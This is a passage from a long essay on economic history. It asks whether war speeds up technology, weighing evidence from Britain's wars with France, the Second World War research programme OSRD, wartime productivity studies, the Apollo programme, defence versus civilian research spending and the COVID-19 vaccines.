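### Wages, coal and useful knowledge

The best-known rival explanations have little to do with war. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that British wages were unusually high and British coal unusually cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were profitable there first. For example, a machine that would save a hundred days of work a year and cost £4 a year to own and run is worth buying where a day's work costs a shilling, because it saves £5 in wages, but not where a day's work costs sixpence and it saves only £2.50. Newcomen's steam engine wasted fuel,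 but it could spread because many of its buyers were coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that women who spun yarn by hand earned very little. This is a problem for Allen's theory, since spinning was one of the first jobs that machines took over. War also has a small, indirect role in his theory, because Allen thinks Britain's success in overseas trade helped raise its wages, and Britain won part of that trade with its navy.

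Mokyr puts more weight on ideas. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), he argues that eighteenth-century Britain had a culture in which scientists, manufacturers and craftsmen shared useful knowledge and expected it to improve daily life. Watt, for example, began thinking about steam after the University of Glasgow asked him to repair a model of Newcomen's engine, and he discussed heat with the chemist Joseph Black. France had excellent scientists too, so Mokyr also relies on the skill of British mechanics to explain why Britain was first. His explanation fits Hanson's observation about scientific journals, but culture is harder to measure than wages.

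The dates of the main inventions are also evidence against war as the trigger. Britain was at peace for about 22 of the 30 years between 1763 and 1793. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine and Watt's condenser (both patented in 1769) and Henry Cort's process for refining iron with coal (1784) date from those peaceful years, though Samuel Crompton invented his spinning mule in wartime, in 1779. Cort supplied iron to the navy, so military demand may have contributed to his invention even in peacetime, but none of these men needed a war to be under way.

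### Wars without an Industrial Revolution

War was not enough to start industrialisation, since many societies fought for generations without industrialising. Japan's warlords adopted firearms in the 1540s and soon made them in large numbers, but the country built its first modern industries only in the nineteenth century. Indian states fought each other throughout the eighteenth century. The Dutch Republic is perhaps the best comparison, because it was rich and commercial, had good banks and fought many of the same wars as Britain, yet it industrialised decades later.

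Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has found that war did have a large effect on the growth of states. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), which he wrote with Thomas Currie and others, simulates Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 as a grid of small communities. In the model, institutions that help large groups cooperate burden the communities that have them, and survive mainly where war is intense. War intensifies as chariots and cavalry spread outwards from the steppe. The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states actually appeared.

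A simulation can fit for the wrong reasons, so Turchin and a larger group turned to historical data. *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022) uses Seshat, a database of facts about hundreds of past societies, such as population, layers of government and types of weapon. The group tested which of 17 possible causes predicted how large and complex a society later became. The best combination was more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

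These results are about the size and organisation of states, and a bigger state doesn't necessarily have faster-growing technology. In Hanson's model, world output kept doubling about every 900 years while cavalry and iron weapons were helping to build empires. Turchin's group also studied what made weapons improve, in *Rise of the War Machines* (2021). World population, contact between regions, and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding predicted better weapons, but the size and sophistication of individual states hardly mattered. So even military technology seems to have depended largely on the kind of feedback that some people expect to produce a Singularity without a trigger.

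Over thousands of years, war helped to build large, organised states. Industry may have required such states, in which case war helped to make the Industrial Revolution possible. This is the best remaining argument that war was necessary, but it is hard to test because no part of Europe was at peace long enough to serve as a comparison. The argument also concerns ancient and medieval wars, and the states they helped to build already exist.

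The evidence from the eighteenth-century wars best supports the claim that war changes which technologies come first, since fighting France moved Britain towards coal and home-produced iron sooner. It is much less clear whether those wars brought the Industrial Revolution forward at all. Wilkinson's cylinders might have brought it forward by a few years, but the war debts Williamson describes might have delayed it by as many as fifteen.

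## What the Second World War did to invention and productivity

The Second World War left much better records than Britain's wars with France, and economists have used its contracts, patents and factory reports to measure its effects. The best study of invention suggests that the war greatly stimulated it, but the best-known recent study of productivity suggests that the war set productivity back.

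### How OSRD worked

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Foundations and companies funded most university science, and many academics worried that public money might restrict their freedom. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. In 1941 Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medical research and put more effort into turning results into working equipment.

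OSRD contracted most of its research out to universities and companies. For problems that were hard to divide, such as radar, it funded large new laboratories at universities, and scientists moved from all over the country to work in them. Every project had to help win the war, so OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which seemed more useful for a later war. Some projects failed, including an attempt to make penicillin synthetically.

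Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 contracts issued by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The 461 contractors reported 7,910 inventions. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the pre-war share and almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War. The subjects of research also changed, with radar accounting for 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940 but 6.6% of OSRD patents.

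### Where the patents went

Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, and tracked patenting in the clusters from 1930 to 1970.

OSRD chose places with good researchers, who would have patented a lot anyway, so a higher patent count after the war wouldn't by itself show that the funding had an effect. The study therefore compares how patenting changed over time. Until 1940, it grew at the same pace in heavily and lightly funded clusters. The heavily funded ones moved sharply ahead during the war, fell back when it ended, and then pulled ahead again. By 1970 they were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than unfunded clusters, after allowing for their different starting points.

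The most dramatic case is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where OSRD set up radar laboratories at MIT and Harvard. Patents in communications there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen to more than ten times that level.

Matching trends before the war are good evidence, but OSRD could still have picked fields that were about to grow rapidly anyway. The concern is greatest for electronics, which accounts for most of the effect. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose its projects for military need and gave little thought to civilian demand after the war. They also find that, within electronics alone, counties with more funding gained more, so the field's general growth can't be the whole explanation.

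The effect lasted long after OSRD closed. Later patents that built directly on OSRD's inventions explain almost none of this persistence, and neither do patents by its former contractors. The military kept funding many of the same places during the Cold War, but the effect was similar in clusters that received a lot of this money and clusters that received little. Gross and Sampat think the clusters' growth became self-sustaining. Companies moved in from elsewhere, new ones started up, and inventors drew more on their neighbours' work. The biggest patent holder's share also fell, so clusters that one company had dominated became more varied.

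This is some of the best evidence that a temporary burst of spending can start growth that continues after the spending ends. But the whole effect came from places where research was already strong, the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large in places with a leading university.

The study also measures the gaps between clusters, as Gross and Sampat say plainly, so it shows where invention went but not how much the war added in total. Suppose a funded town and an unfunded town each produce 100 patents a year, and after the war inventors responsible for 20 of those patents move to the funded town. It now produces 120 and the other 80, a lead of 50%, although the total hasn't changed. Some invention did move this way. Lightly funded clusters declined after the war, and companies shifted research from other counties into the heavily funded clusters.

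To get closer to a national total, the study compared the United States with Britain and France. In the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50% more after the war than patenting in the other two countries. The comparison removes any general difference between the countries, such as war damage that reduced French invention equally in every field. But the result would look much the same if American inventors had switched from other fields to electronics without producing more patents overall. So the study is strong evidence that the war changed the direction of American invention and weaker evidence that it increased the amount.

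Counting only breakthrough patents makes the war look worse for invention. Bryan Kelly and his colleagues compared the wording of almost all US patents from 1840 to 2010 to find breakthroughs, meaning patents unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones. According to the economist Alexander Field, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, they found that breakthroughs peaked in the 1930s, mainly in the first half of the decade, and dipped during the war. Bush thought the war had used up a stock of basic scientific knowledge faster than anyone was replacing it.

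### The bomb without the war

We can't tell from patent counts how much later a particular technology would have arrived in peacetime. The war clearly mattered most to the atomic bomb from 1942, when large-scale work began. Until then, physicists worked on a fairly small scale, with OSRD supporting groups at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley. In the three years before the Trinity test, the United States built enormous plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium, and tried several methods at once because nobody knew which would work.

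Historians have mostly avoided estimating when an atomic bomb would have been built in peacetime, and there is no accepted date. Starr thought fission would have remained largely an academic subject, which implies a very long delay, but he was talking mainly about reactors. Any estimate has to rest on rough judgements about each stage of the work.

Without the war, nuclear physics would probably have advanced with little delay. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris showed that a splitting uranium nucleus releases extra neutrons, which could split more nuclei, and applied for a patent on a uranium explosive. In peacetime, physicists in several countries would have kept publishing such results, and somebody would probably have built a small reactor in the 1940s. Reactors produce plutonium, so the basic idea of a plutonium bomb would have followed.

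The project's $2 billion was more than a fifth of everything the US government spent in 1939, so Ruttan's doubts about peacetime funding for the plants are reasonable. But governments later paid for bombs without a world war. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. All three knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which made the decision much easier, and all three feared a future war. A world without the Second World War would still have had rival powers, though, and the necessary equipment would have become more affordable as economies grew. A delay of roughly five to twenty years seems plausible, though a longer estimate would be reasonable for a very peaceful world.

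The war also held back work on the atomic bomb in some countries. Ord calls the bomb's development something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers attempted it. Only the United States, which was rich and out of range of enemy bombers, finished before the war ended. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude from the American project's costs, staff numbers and facilities that a uranium bomb was technically and economically beyond Germany's reach.

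### Radar, jets and penicillin

People often credit the war with radar, jet aircraft and penicillin, but work on all three had started before it.

Several countries were developing radar separately by the mid-1930s, largely because they feared bombers, and Britain had a working chain of stations when the war began. The war's main contribution was microwave radar, whose shorter waves made a precise set small enough to fit in an aircraft. In 1946 MIT claimed that five years of work had moved the field forward by 25 years, which would imply a delay of twenty years without the war. But MIT was praising its own laboratory, and there was also peacetime demand, since airlines and shipping companies had a use for radar and television makers needed some of the same electronics. A delay of five to ten years is easier to believe, although radar would also have started later if nobody had feared a war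 in the 1930s.

Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in Britain in 1930, and a German jet aircraft flew in August 1939, a few days before the war began. Field thinks jets might have arrived just as quickly in peacetime, since aircraft design was already advancing fast (*The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, 2017). That may be too optimistic, because early jet engines burned a lot of fuel and wore out quickly, and air forces were more willing than airlines to accept these drawbacks. Still, peace seems unlikely to have delayed jets by more than a few years.

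Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but nobody turned it into a practical drug until a team at Oxford began working on it just before the war. British companies were too busy with war work to mass-produce it, so in 1941 the Oxford scientists took it to the United States, where OSRD and other agencies helped companies learn to make it on a large scale. The war therefore slowed production in Britain but sped it up in the United States. Even without the war, companies would have had good reason to invest in penicillin once doctors had seen it save patients, so large-scale production would probably have come only a few years later.

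### Why Field thinks the war was a setback

The United States built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, and factories needed fewer hours for each one as they gained practice. Field (2025) thinks this experience made American industry less productive after the war, although many economists concluded that it made industry much more productive. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.40% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941.

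At those rates, TFP was about 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941. If the earlier growth had continued, it would have been about 24% higher than in 1941. The difference equals ten years of progress at the earlier pace, so on Field's figures the war set manufacturing productivity back about ten years (a counterfactual delay of minus ten years). This probably overstates the setback, because nobody knows whether such fast growth would have lasted.

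Field chose 1941 and 1948 because he considers both essentially peacetime years. By Pearl Harbor, the United States had spent barely 5% of what it would spend on the military from 1940 to the end of the war, and had made only one in twelve of its wartime aircraft. By 1948 it had returned to civilian production. He measured output as the value that factories added, adjusted for changes in consumer prices, and labour by the number of full-time workers and their weekly hours. For capital, he combined private factories and equipment with those the government had paid for. He gave labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, as economists often do.

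Capital grew by 6.75% a year, which on its own should have raised output by about 2% a year. Yet output per hour of work hardly rose, so TFP fell. The size of the fall depends on the capital figure, and a factory full of special tools for making bombers may have been of little use by 1948. If useful capital grew by only 2% a year, TFP growth would be about 1.4 percentage points higher, or roughly zero. Field's decline would then disappear, but manufacturing would still have gone seven years without any gain in TFP, after twelve years of rapid growth.

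Productivity during the war itself is hard to measure because weapons are very hard to price. American factories made the B-24 bomber and then the larger B-29, which cost about three times as much. The B-29 could fly further, carried more bombs and had a pressurised cabin. Suppose a factory that made 300 B-24s a year switches to making 100 B-29s with the same workers and machines. Its output hasn't changed if a B-29 is worth three B-24s, but has fallen by a third if it is worth only two. No ordinary customers were buying bombers, so there was no market price to show what a B-29 was worth. Officials at the time assumed that weapons prices had stayed flat.

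Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, then partly recovered, though he trusts the figures for the war years less. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, the shortages and hoarding that followed, and the loss of supplies to enemy action. Productivity improved between 1942 and 1943 as workers got used to the new products, but not enough to offset the disruption of 1942. It fell again when factories changed products a second time.

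He thinks wartime learning didn't last because most of it concerned products the country soon stopped making. Twenty-one American aircraft types had wartime production runs of more than 5,000, and factories had stopped making most of them by the end of 1945. The B-52, a typical bomber of the next generation, had a run of 742. Owners also scrapped many of the specialised machine tools.

Meanwhile, manufacturers stopped learning from civilian production. The government halted production of cars in February 1942, and of refrigerators and washing machines soon after. Commercial television had appeared at the 1939 New York World's Fair, but Field estimates the war delayed its mass production by at least six years.

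*Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a set of articles about Field's book, says that other war economies probably had problems similar to those in the United States. Field points out that American factory workers produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914, and that the military build-ups during the Korean and Vietnam wars and under President Reagan at first reduced manufacturing productivity.

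### Gordon's economic miracle

The economist Robert Gordon takes the opposite view in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He calls the war an economic miracle and argues that its gains were permanent because "people do not forget". He estimates that TFP across the economy grew almost twice as fast in the 1940s as in the 1930s. Field says this estimate depends on using 1940 as the dividing year, when unemployment was still close to 15%. TFP usually looks low in a slump because companies keep workers and machines that they aren't fully using. Dividing the decades at 1940 therefore makes growth look slower in the 1930s and faster in the 1940s.

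| Calculation for the whole economy | TFP growth before the war | TFP growth across the war |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1930–40 and 1940–50 | 1.8% a year | 3.4% a year |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.8% | At most 2.6% |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Field, with Gordon's changes to capital as well | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Moving the dividing year by one year removes the wartime surge that Gordon finds. Field's stronger claim, that growth slowed a great deal, depends on his adjustment for unemployment, which was still just under 10% in 1941. He assumes that each percentage point of unemployment lowers total factor productivity by about 1%. If the true effect is smaller, growth across the war was only slightly slower than before it.

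Even on Field's figures, TFP outside manufacturing rose. Shops, railways and power companies became more efficient, although the war had left them short of new equipment. Field suggests paying more attention to "learning by doing without". These businesses were still selling much the same services in 1948, so they could keep using what they had learned.

### What the aircraft factories learned

Field doesn't deny that individual factories improved. It is hard to tell why they did, because although factories with more orders became more productive, the government also gave orders to the factories it expected to perform well.

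Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, avoided this problem. Military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters, which had little to do with the efficiency of any one factory. So he predicted the orders for each production line from the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all the other lines were making. If the country needed more bombers, even a badly run bomber line would get more orders.

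Ilzetzki used monthly reports from 61 factories, which recorded how many hours of work went into the latest aircraft of each model. Because he counted aircraft of the same model, he didn't need to know their value. An extra 1% of demand raised a factory's TFP by about a third of 1%. Factories already using their buildings and machines heavily gained about twice as much as the others. Managers under pressure replaced hand-fitting with production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried harder to stop workers from staying away or quitting.

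In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied a wider range of products, including ships, trucks and ammunition. They wanted to separate the effect of experience from improvements that would have come with time anyway. This is very difficult when production grows steadily, as it usually does, because experience and time rise together. But during the war, production of many weapons rose sharply and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and later dropped sharply, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling.

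They fitted the equation

log(cost) = a − b·log(experience) − c·time

where experience is the total number made so far, b measures how much it lowers costs, and c is the steady fall that happens regardless. They did this with three sets of data:

| Data | Fall in cost when experience doubles | Extra fall each month | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
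| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience explains most of the rest, so the two effects were roughly equal overall. The contract figures are the least reliable, because the effect of experience vanishes when each type of product is given its own time trend. The time trend also doesn't necessarily show what would have happened in peacetime, because it would include any across-the-board cost reductions from war research, better management and methods borrowed from other factories.

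The two studies disagree about what drove the improvement. Lafond and colleagues find that experience matters and the current rate of production hardly does. Ilzetzki finds that the effect of experience fades quickly once he accounts for current production, though he warns that the two are hard to separate. The disagreement may not matter much for Field's argument, because the pressure on factories ended with the orders, and much of their practice was with products that they stopped making in 1945.

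### How costs and productivity could fall together

Costs can fall for every product while productivity falls overall. In a made-up example, a factory needs 10 hours of work in 1941 to make $100 worth of washing machines at constant prices. In 1942 it switches to gun parts and at first needs 20 hours for the same value of output. By 1945 it has cut this to 13. It then returns to washing machines with new tools and a partly new workforce, starts at 12 hours, and gets down to 11 by 1948. An economist who studied either product after 1941 would see rapid learning, yet the factory is less productive in 1948 than in 1941. This is essentially how Field's results fit with those of Ilzetzki and of Lafond and his colleagues.

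Some wartime skills probably carried over into peacetime. Ilzetzki finds that factories that had built large numbers of aircraft took out more patents in the decade after the war, though only if they had been working close to capacity. The aircraft industry also learned to use production lines, but carmakers had used them for decades, and few postwar aircraft sold in large enough numbers to need them. American factories built more than 18,000 B-24s in a few years, while Boeing took half a century to build nearly 9,700 737s.

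Field could be right about productivity and Gross and Sampat right about invention. Field's comparison ends in 1948, but the funded clusters didn't start growing quickly until the 1950s. The war could have left factories less efficient in 1948 and still steered researchers towards electronics, where the benefits came much later. Whether those benefits eventually made up for the lost years depends on how quickly electronics would have grown without the war, which neither side has measured.

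### The productive 1930s

By Field's figures, productivity grew much faster in the 1930s than in the war years, despite the Depression. If a disaster can speed up technology, the Depression may be a better example than the war.

The worst years give this idea little support. Between 1929 and 1933, manufacturing output fell by half and hours of work by 40%, so output per hour fell by about a sixth. The gains came during the recovery. Hard times may still have helped. Weak companies closed, which raises average productivity even if no other company improves, and the survivors had to manage with little new equipment, as the railways did during the war. Governments also built roads, bridges, tunnels and dams. Conversable Economist quotes Field's estimate that such public capital grew by 4.17% a year between 1929 and 1941, but by only 0.15% between 1941 and 1948.

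But much of the progress probably had older causes. Factories had been switching from steam to electric motors since well before 1929, and companies had set up research laboratories in the 1920s. Many of the breakthrough patents of the early 1930s must have come from work that began before the crash. The Depression is more likely to have caused the public works, since unemployment was a major reason for building them. Even so, a government could have paid for the same roads and dams in good times, and industry would still have benefited.

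## Whether war itself matters, or the money and urgency it brings

War tends to change research in several ways at once. The government spends more, promises to buy the results, accepts failure and waste, and lets one body set priorities. Companies share patents and secrets, and scientists leave their own work for a common problem. A government that can build dams without a depression may also be able to fund a radar laboratory in peacetime. If a peacetime government can bring about the same changes, war isn't necessary even for technologies that came out of one.

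Each change has happened in peacetime at least once:

| Change | Wartime example | Peacetime example |
|---|---|---|
| More money | $2 billion for the atomic bomb | $5.9 billion for NASA in 1966 alone |
| A guaranteed buyer | Army and navy orders for aircraft | Germany's fixed price for solar power, from 2000 |
| Tolerance of failure | Several ways of enriching uranium at once | Six failed Ranger moon probes before the first success in 1964 |
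| Central direction | OSRD | NASA's moon programme |
| Pooled patents and secrets | The American aircraft makers' patent pool of 1917 | Daily release of DNA sequences by the Human Genome Project |
| People moved to one problem | Physicists who joined the radar laboratory at MIT | About 400,000 people working for NASA and its contractors by 1965 |

Germany's solar law worked much like military procurement. It guaranteed producers of solar power a fixed price for twenty years, well above the market price, and electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. Manufacturers expanded, first in Germany and then in China, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. No enemy was involved, although the first important customers for solar cells were satellite builders in the space race.

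Making all six changes at once is much harder. The United States halted car production in 1942 to make weapons, but few democracies would do the same for a research project in peacetime. Voters also forgive waste more easily when the alternative is losing a war.

### Sputnik and Apollo

The space race is the best test of whether a threat can have the same effect as a war. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two months later the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. According to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), the US government had known a Soviet launch was close, but the failure frightened the public. In response, the government set up two agencies in 1958. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) took over civilian space work, and ARPA, which later built ARPANET, was to develop the military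 uses of space.

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from 0.9% of federal spending that year to 4.4% in 1966. In 2021 dollars, the 1966 budget was about $51 billion, while the entire atomic bomb project of the Second World War cost roughly $30 billion. The United States spent this much on space without fighting the Soviet Union. The number of people working for NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. The moon programme, Apollo, met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare.

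The Apollo program is strong evidence that a government doesn't need a war to pay for something enormously expensive and uncertain, but weaker evidence that it would do so without a rival. President Eisenhower told Congress in 1958 that the Soviets were "waging total cold war", and funding shrank once the US had won the race to the Moon. NASA's share of federal spending was below 2% by 1970 and around 1% or less from 1975.

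It is hard to tell whether all this money made the economy more productive, because NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space programme needed, independently of NASA's own choices. They searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties were already doing that kind of work. Then they compared the growth of those industries with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

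*Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview published by the American Economic Association, puts the extra growth of the favoured industries at 35 to 50% in employment, capital and value added. Other industries in the same counties had no measurable gains, nor did neighbouring counties. The favoured companies got bigger without becoming noticeably more productive, and this was still true in the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. The 2023 draft of the research put that figure at about $1.60, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on how it is calculated, but the draft also found no local productivity gains.

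Inventors moved to the places that NASA favoured, which could make a local gain look like a national one. Kantor and Whalley built a model of migration and trade to check for this and concluded that the local and national effects were about the same size. In the published version (2025), they describe the programme's economic effects as "only modest".

Their method can't detect every benefit. It covers manufacturing in large urban counties and money that went to contractors, so it leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and most of the service economy. If every county copied a better way of making chips, productivity would rise everywhere and there would be no difference between counties to measure. Still, Kantor's explanation is plausible. He thinks Apollo was a feat of engineering that combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge.

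### Defence money and civilian money

If money and urgency matter rather than war itself, a dollar of civilian research should do as much for the economy as a dollar of military research. Three groups of economists have studied this with different methods, and their answers at first seem to conflict.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research funding increases private research spending or replaces it, as when a company lets the government pay for work it would have done anyway. They used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French companies. Governments may fund industries because they are already doing well or badly, so the researchers based their estimates on predicted changes in defence research for each industry, which depend less on how the industry was doing at the time.

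In a 2019 draft, Moretti and colleagues found that 10% more government-funded research in an industry led its companies to spend 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, gives a figure of 4.3% for defence research in its summary of the draft. At these rates, if a government spends $10 billion on research in an industry whose companies spend $20 billion, another $1 billion of public money brings in about $1 billion of private money. Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that companies in the same industry abroad did more research too.

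Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked at the whole US economy instead. They collected the research budgets that Congress approved for five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large changes. They read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to learn the reason for each, and dropped the 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. They then followed productivity for fifteen years after the remaining changes.

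Civilian research had little effect on productivity for several years. By year fifteen, a budget increase that added 1% to the government's research capital (the accumulated value of its past research) had raised business total factor productivity by about 0.2%. The effect is statistically significant from about the eighth year. Part of the gain was indirect, because states also built more schools, roads and water systems. Without that part, the gain is about 0.11%.

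A 0.11% rise in output would be a large return on a 1% increase in government research capital, because that capital is small relative to the economy. It has averaged about 6.6% of US output since the war. In an economy that produces $1,000 a year, adding 1% to research capital costs 66 cents. If it raises output by 0.11%, the gain is $1.10 a year, or about $1.67 a year for every dollar spent. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates of the return range from 140 to 210% a year, depending on the method.

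For defence research they found no such gain. Productivity rose between about two and eight years after a budget increase and then fell back. By year fifteen the estimate was negative, but too imprecise to tell apart from zero. They suggest that secrecy keeps military results from spreading. Defence money also goes to different work, with up to 66 cents of each extra dollar spent on developing products. Up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went on basic research, which others are more likely to be able to use. Military research may also take longer than fifteen years to reach civilian industry. The electronics that grew out of wartime radar took about that long.

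Fieldhouse and Mertens's results differ from those of Moretti and colleagues mostly in timing and scope. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that defence research increased private research, by up to 85 cents per dollar after about five years, but this later reversed, leaving private research capital as much as 88 cents lower. A study that follows industries for a few years would mainly measure the initial increase. Comparing industries has the same weakness as comparing OSRD's clusters, because research that has only moved from one industry to another can look like a gain.

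The two studies that cover NASA are harder to reconcile. Fieldhouse and Mertens found an effect of about 0.2% whether they used only NASA's budget or left it out. Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gains from NASA contracts. One explanation is that the benefits came through universities and ideas that spread across the whole country, and national data capture such benefits better. Another is that the 1960s were a good decade for productivity for other reasons, and a national study can't separate these from the space programme as well as Kantor and Whalley's design can.

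Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, used a record of news about future military spending going back to 1890, on the grounds that wars abroad rarely start because of the state of the American economy. The ratio of total extra output to total extra government spending was about 0.6 after one year, 1.0 after five, and 1.77 after fifteen. The last figure has a standard deviation of 0.66, so the true value could easily be close to 1. Private investment and patenting fell in the first few years and recovered later, which fits both Field's finding that the Second World War hurt productivity in the 1940s and the later growth of the places that OSRD had funded.

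This apparent support for the view that war helps growth depends on very few events. The result holds without the Second World War, and also without any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War. When all three are excluded, the long-run effects become small and statistically insignificant. The remaining evidence comes mostly from the Cold War and after, roughly the period in which Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain from defence research. Also, 125 years contain only eight separate fifteen-year periods, so nobody can be very confident about what happens fifteen years after a shock.

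Antolin-Diaz and Surico think military spending helps in the long run because it shifts government spending towards research. Research was the only category of public spending still clearly higher ten years after news of a military buildup. To test this, they looked at unexpected increases in public research spending, whatever their cause. Productivity and output rose more, and for longer, after these increases than after military news. The two kinds of shock were only weakly correlated (0.17). The Korean War, for instance, brought a large increase in military spending without a large increase in research.

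So research seems to matter more than war. But the biggest rises in public research came with the Manhattan Project, ARPA and Apollo, and President Reagan's missile defence plan. Antolin-Diaz and Surico themselves say that military rivalry, first with Germany and then with the Soviet Union, was one of the main motives for large research programmes. Their evidence shows that fighting is unnecessary, but not how much a government with no rival would have spent on research.

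Even the highest of these returns raises the level of productivity without permanently speeding up its growth. If Fieldhouse and Mertens's 0.2% scaled up to a doubling of the government's research capital, productivity would end up about 15% higher. Another 15% would require doubling that capital again.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic brought wartime urgency without a war. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American company Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine on 16 March, and on 11 December US regulators authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years.

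Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and most of the science behind them was much older than the pandemic. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961. In 1990 researchers injected it into mice, whose muscles then made the protein it described. Laboratory-made mRNA set off inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of its building blocks largely prevented this. Other researchers learned to protect RNA inside tiny particles of fat, and in 2018 US regulators approved the first drug that used the method. By 2017 scientists studying MERS, a related virus, had found a way to hold the spike protein on its surface in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

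Much of this work was civilian, but the Pentagon also contributed. In 2013 ARPA (by then called DARPA) promised Moderna up to $25 million, partly because it wanted quick defences against biological weapons.

The crisis money paid for the last stage. In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, a programme of more than $10 billion that supported six vaccines based on three different technologies. The programme paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Pfizer financed its own trials, but the government agreed to pay nearly $2 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators authorised them.

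Backing six vaccines instead of one greatly reduces the risk of ending up with none. Suppose each has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of ending up with nothing is 60% with one vaccine and 0.6⁶, or about 5%, with six. When each month of delay means thousands of deaths and a large loss of output, the extra vaccines are worth paying for, even though one might have been enough.

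The spread of the disease also sped up vaccine testing. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants, and the final analysis needed only 170 cases of COVID-19, which took a few months to accumulate because the virus was so widespread. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to reach that number. More money would have done little to shorten the wait, except by paying for a bigger trial.

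At a rough guess, the first mRNA vaccine would have been approved about five to ten years later without the pandemic, in the second half of the 2020s. Moderna had started testing mRNA vaccines in people in 2015, and a new kind of vaccine often takes ten years or more to get from first human tests to approval. The delay is similar to the one estimated for microwave radar without the Second World War.

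### Which problems suit a crisis programme

In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, written during the pandemic, Gross and Sampat (2020) consider how OSRD's experience could help in other emergencies. They argue that several parts of it are still relevant, especially in a crisis, but caution against generalising too far from the war. They also note that people who call for a new crash programme often invoke the Manhattan Project instead of OSRD's much broader effort.

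AIDS shows why the caution is sensible. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes it and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Despite decades of well-funded work, there is still no approved vaccine. HIV mutates very quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. Almost nobody clears an infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to imitate. Most people recovered from COVID-19, an early sign that a vaccine could work. Money and urgency did help with AIDS drugs, and from 1996 drug combinations turned a usually fatal infection into one that people could live with.

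Cancer is a similar case. In a 1971 speech quoted by Kantor and Whalley, President Nixon asked that cancer research get "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and that sent people to the moon. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke. When Nixon spoke, nobody had yet isolated a human cancer gene. Unlike Apollo's engineers, who knew what they had to build, cancer researchers didn't yet understand the disease or know that it was hundreds of different diseases.

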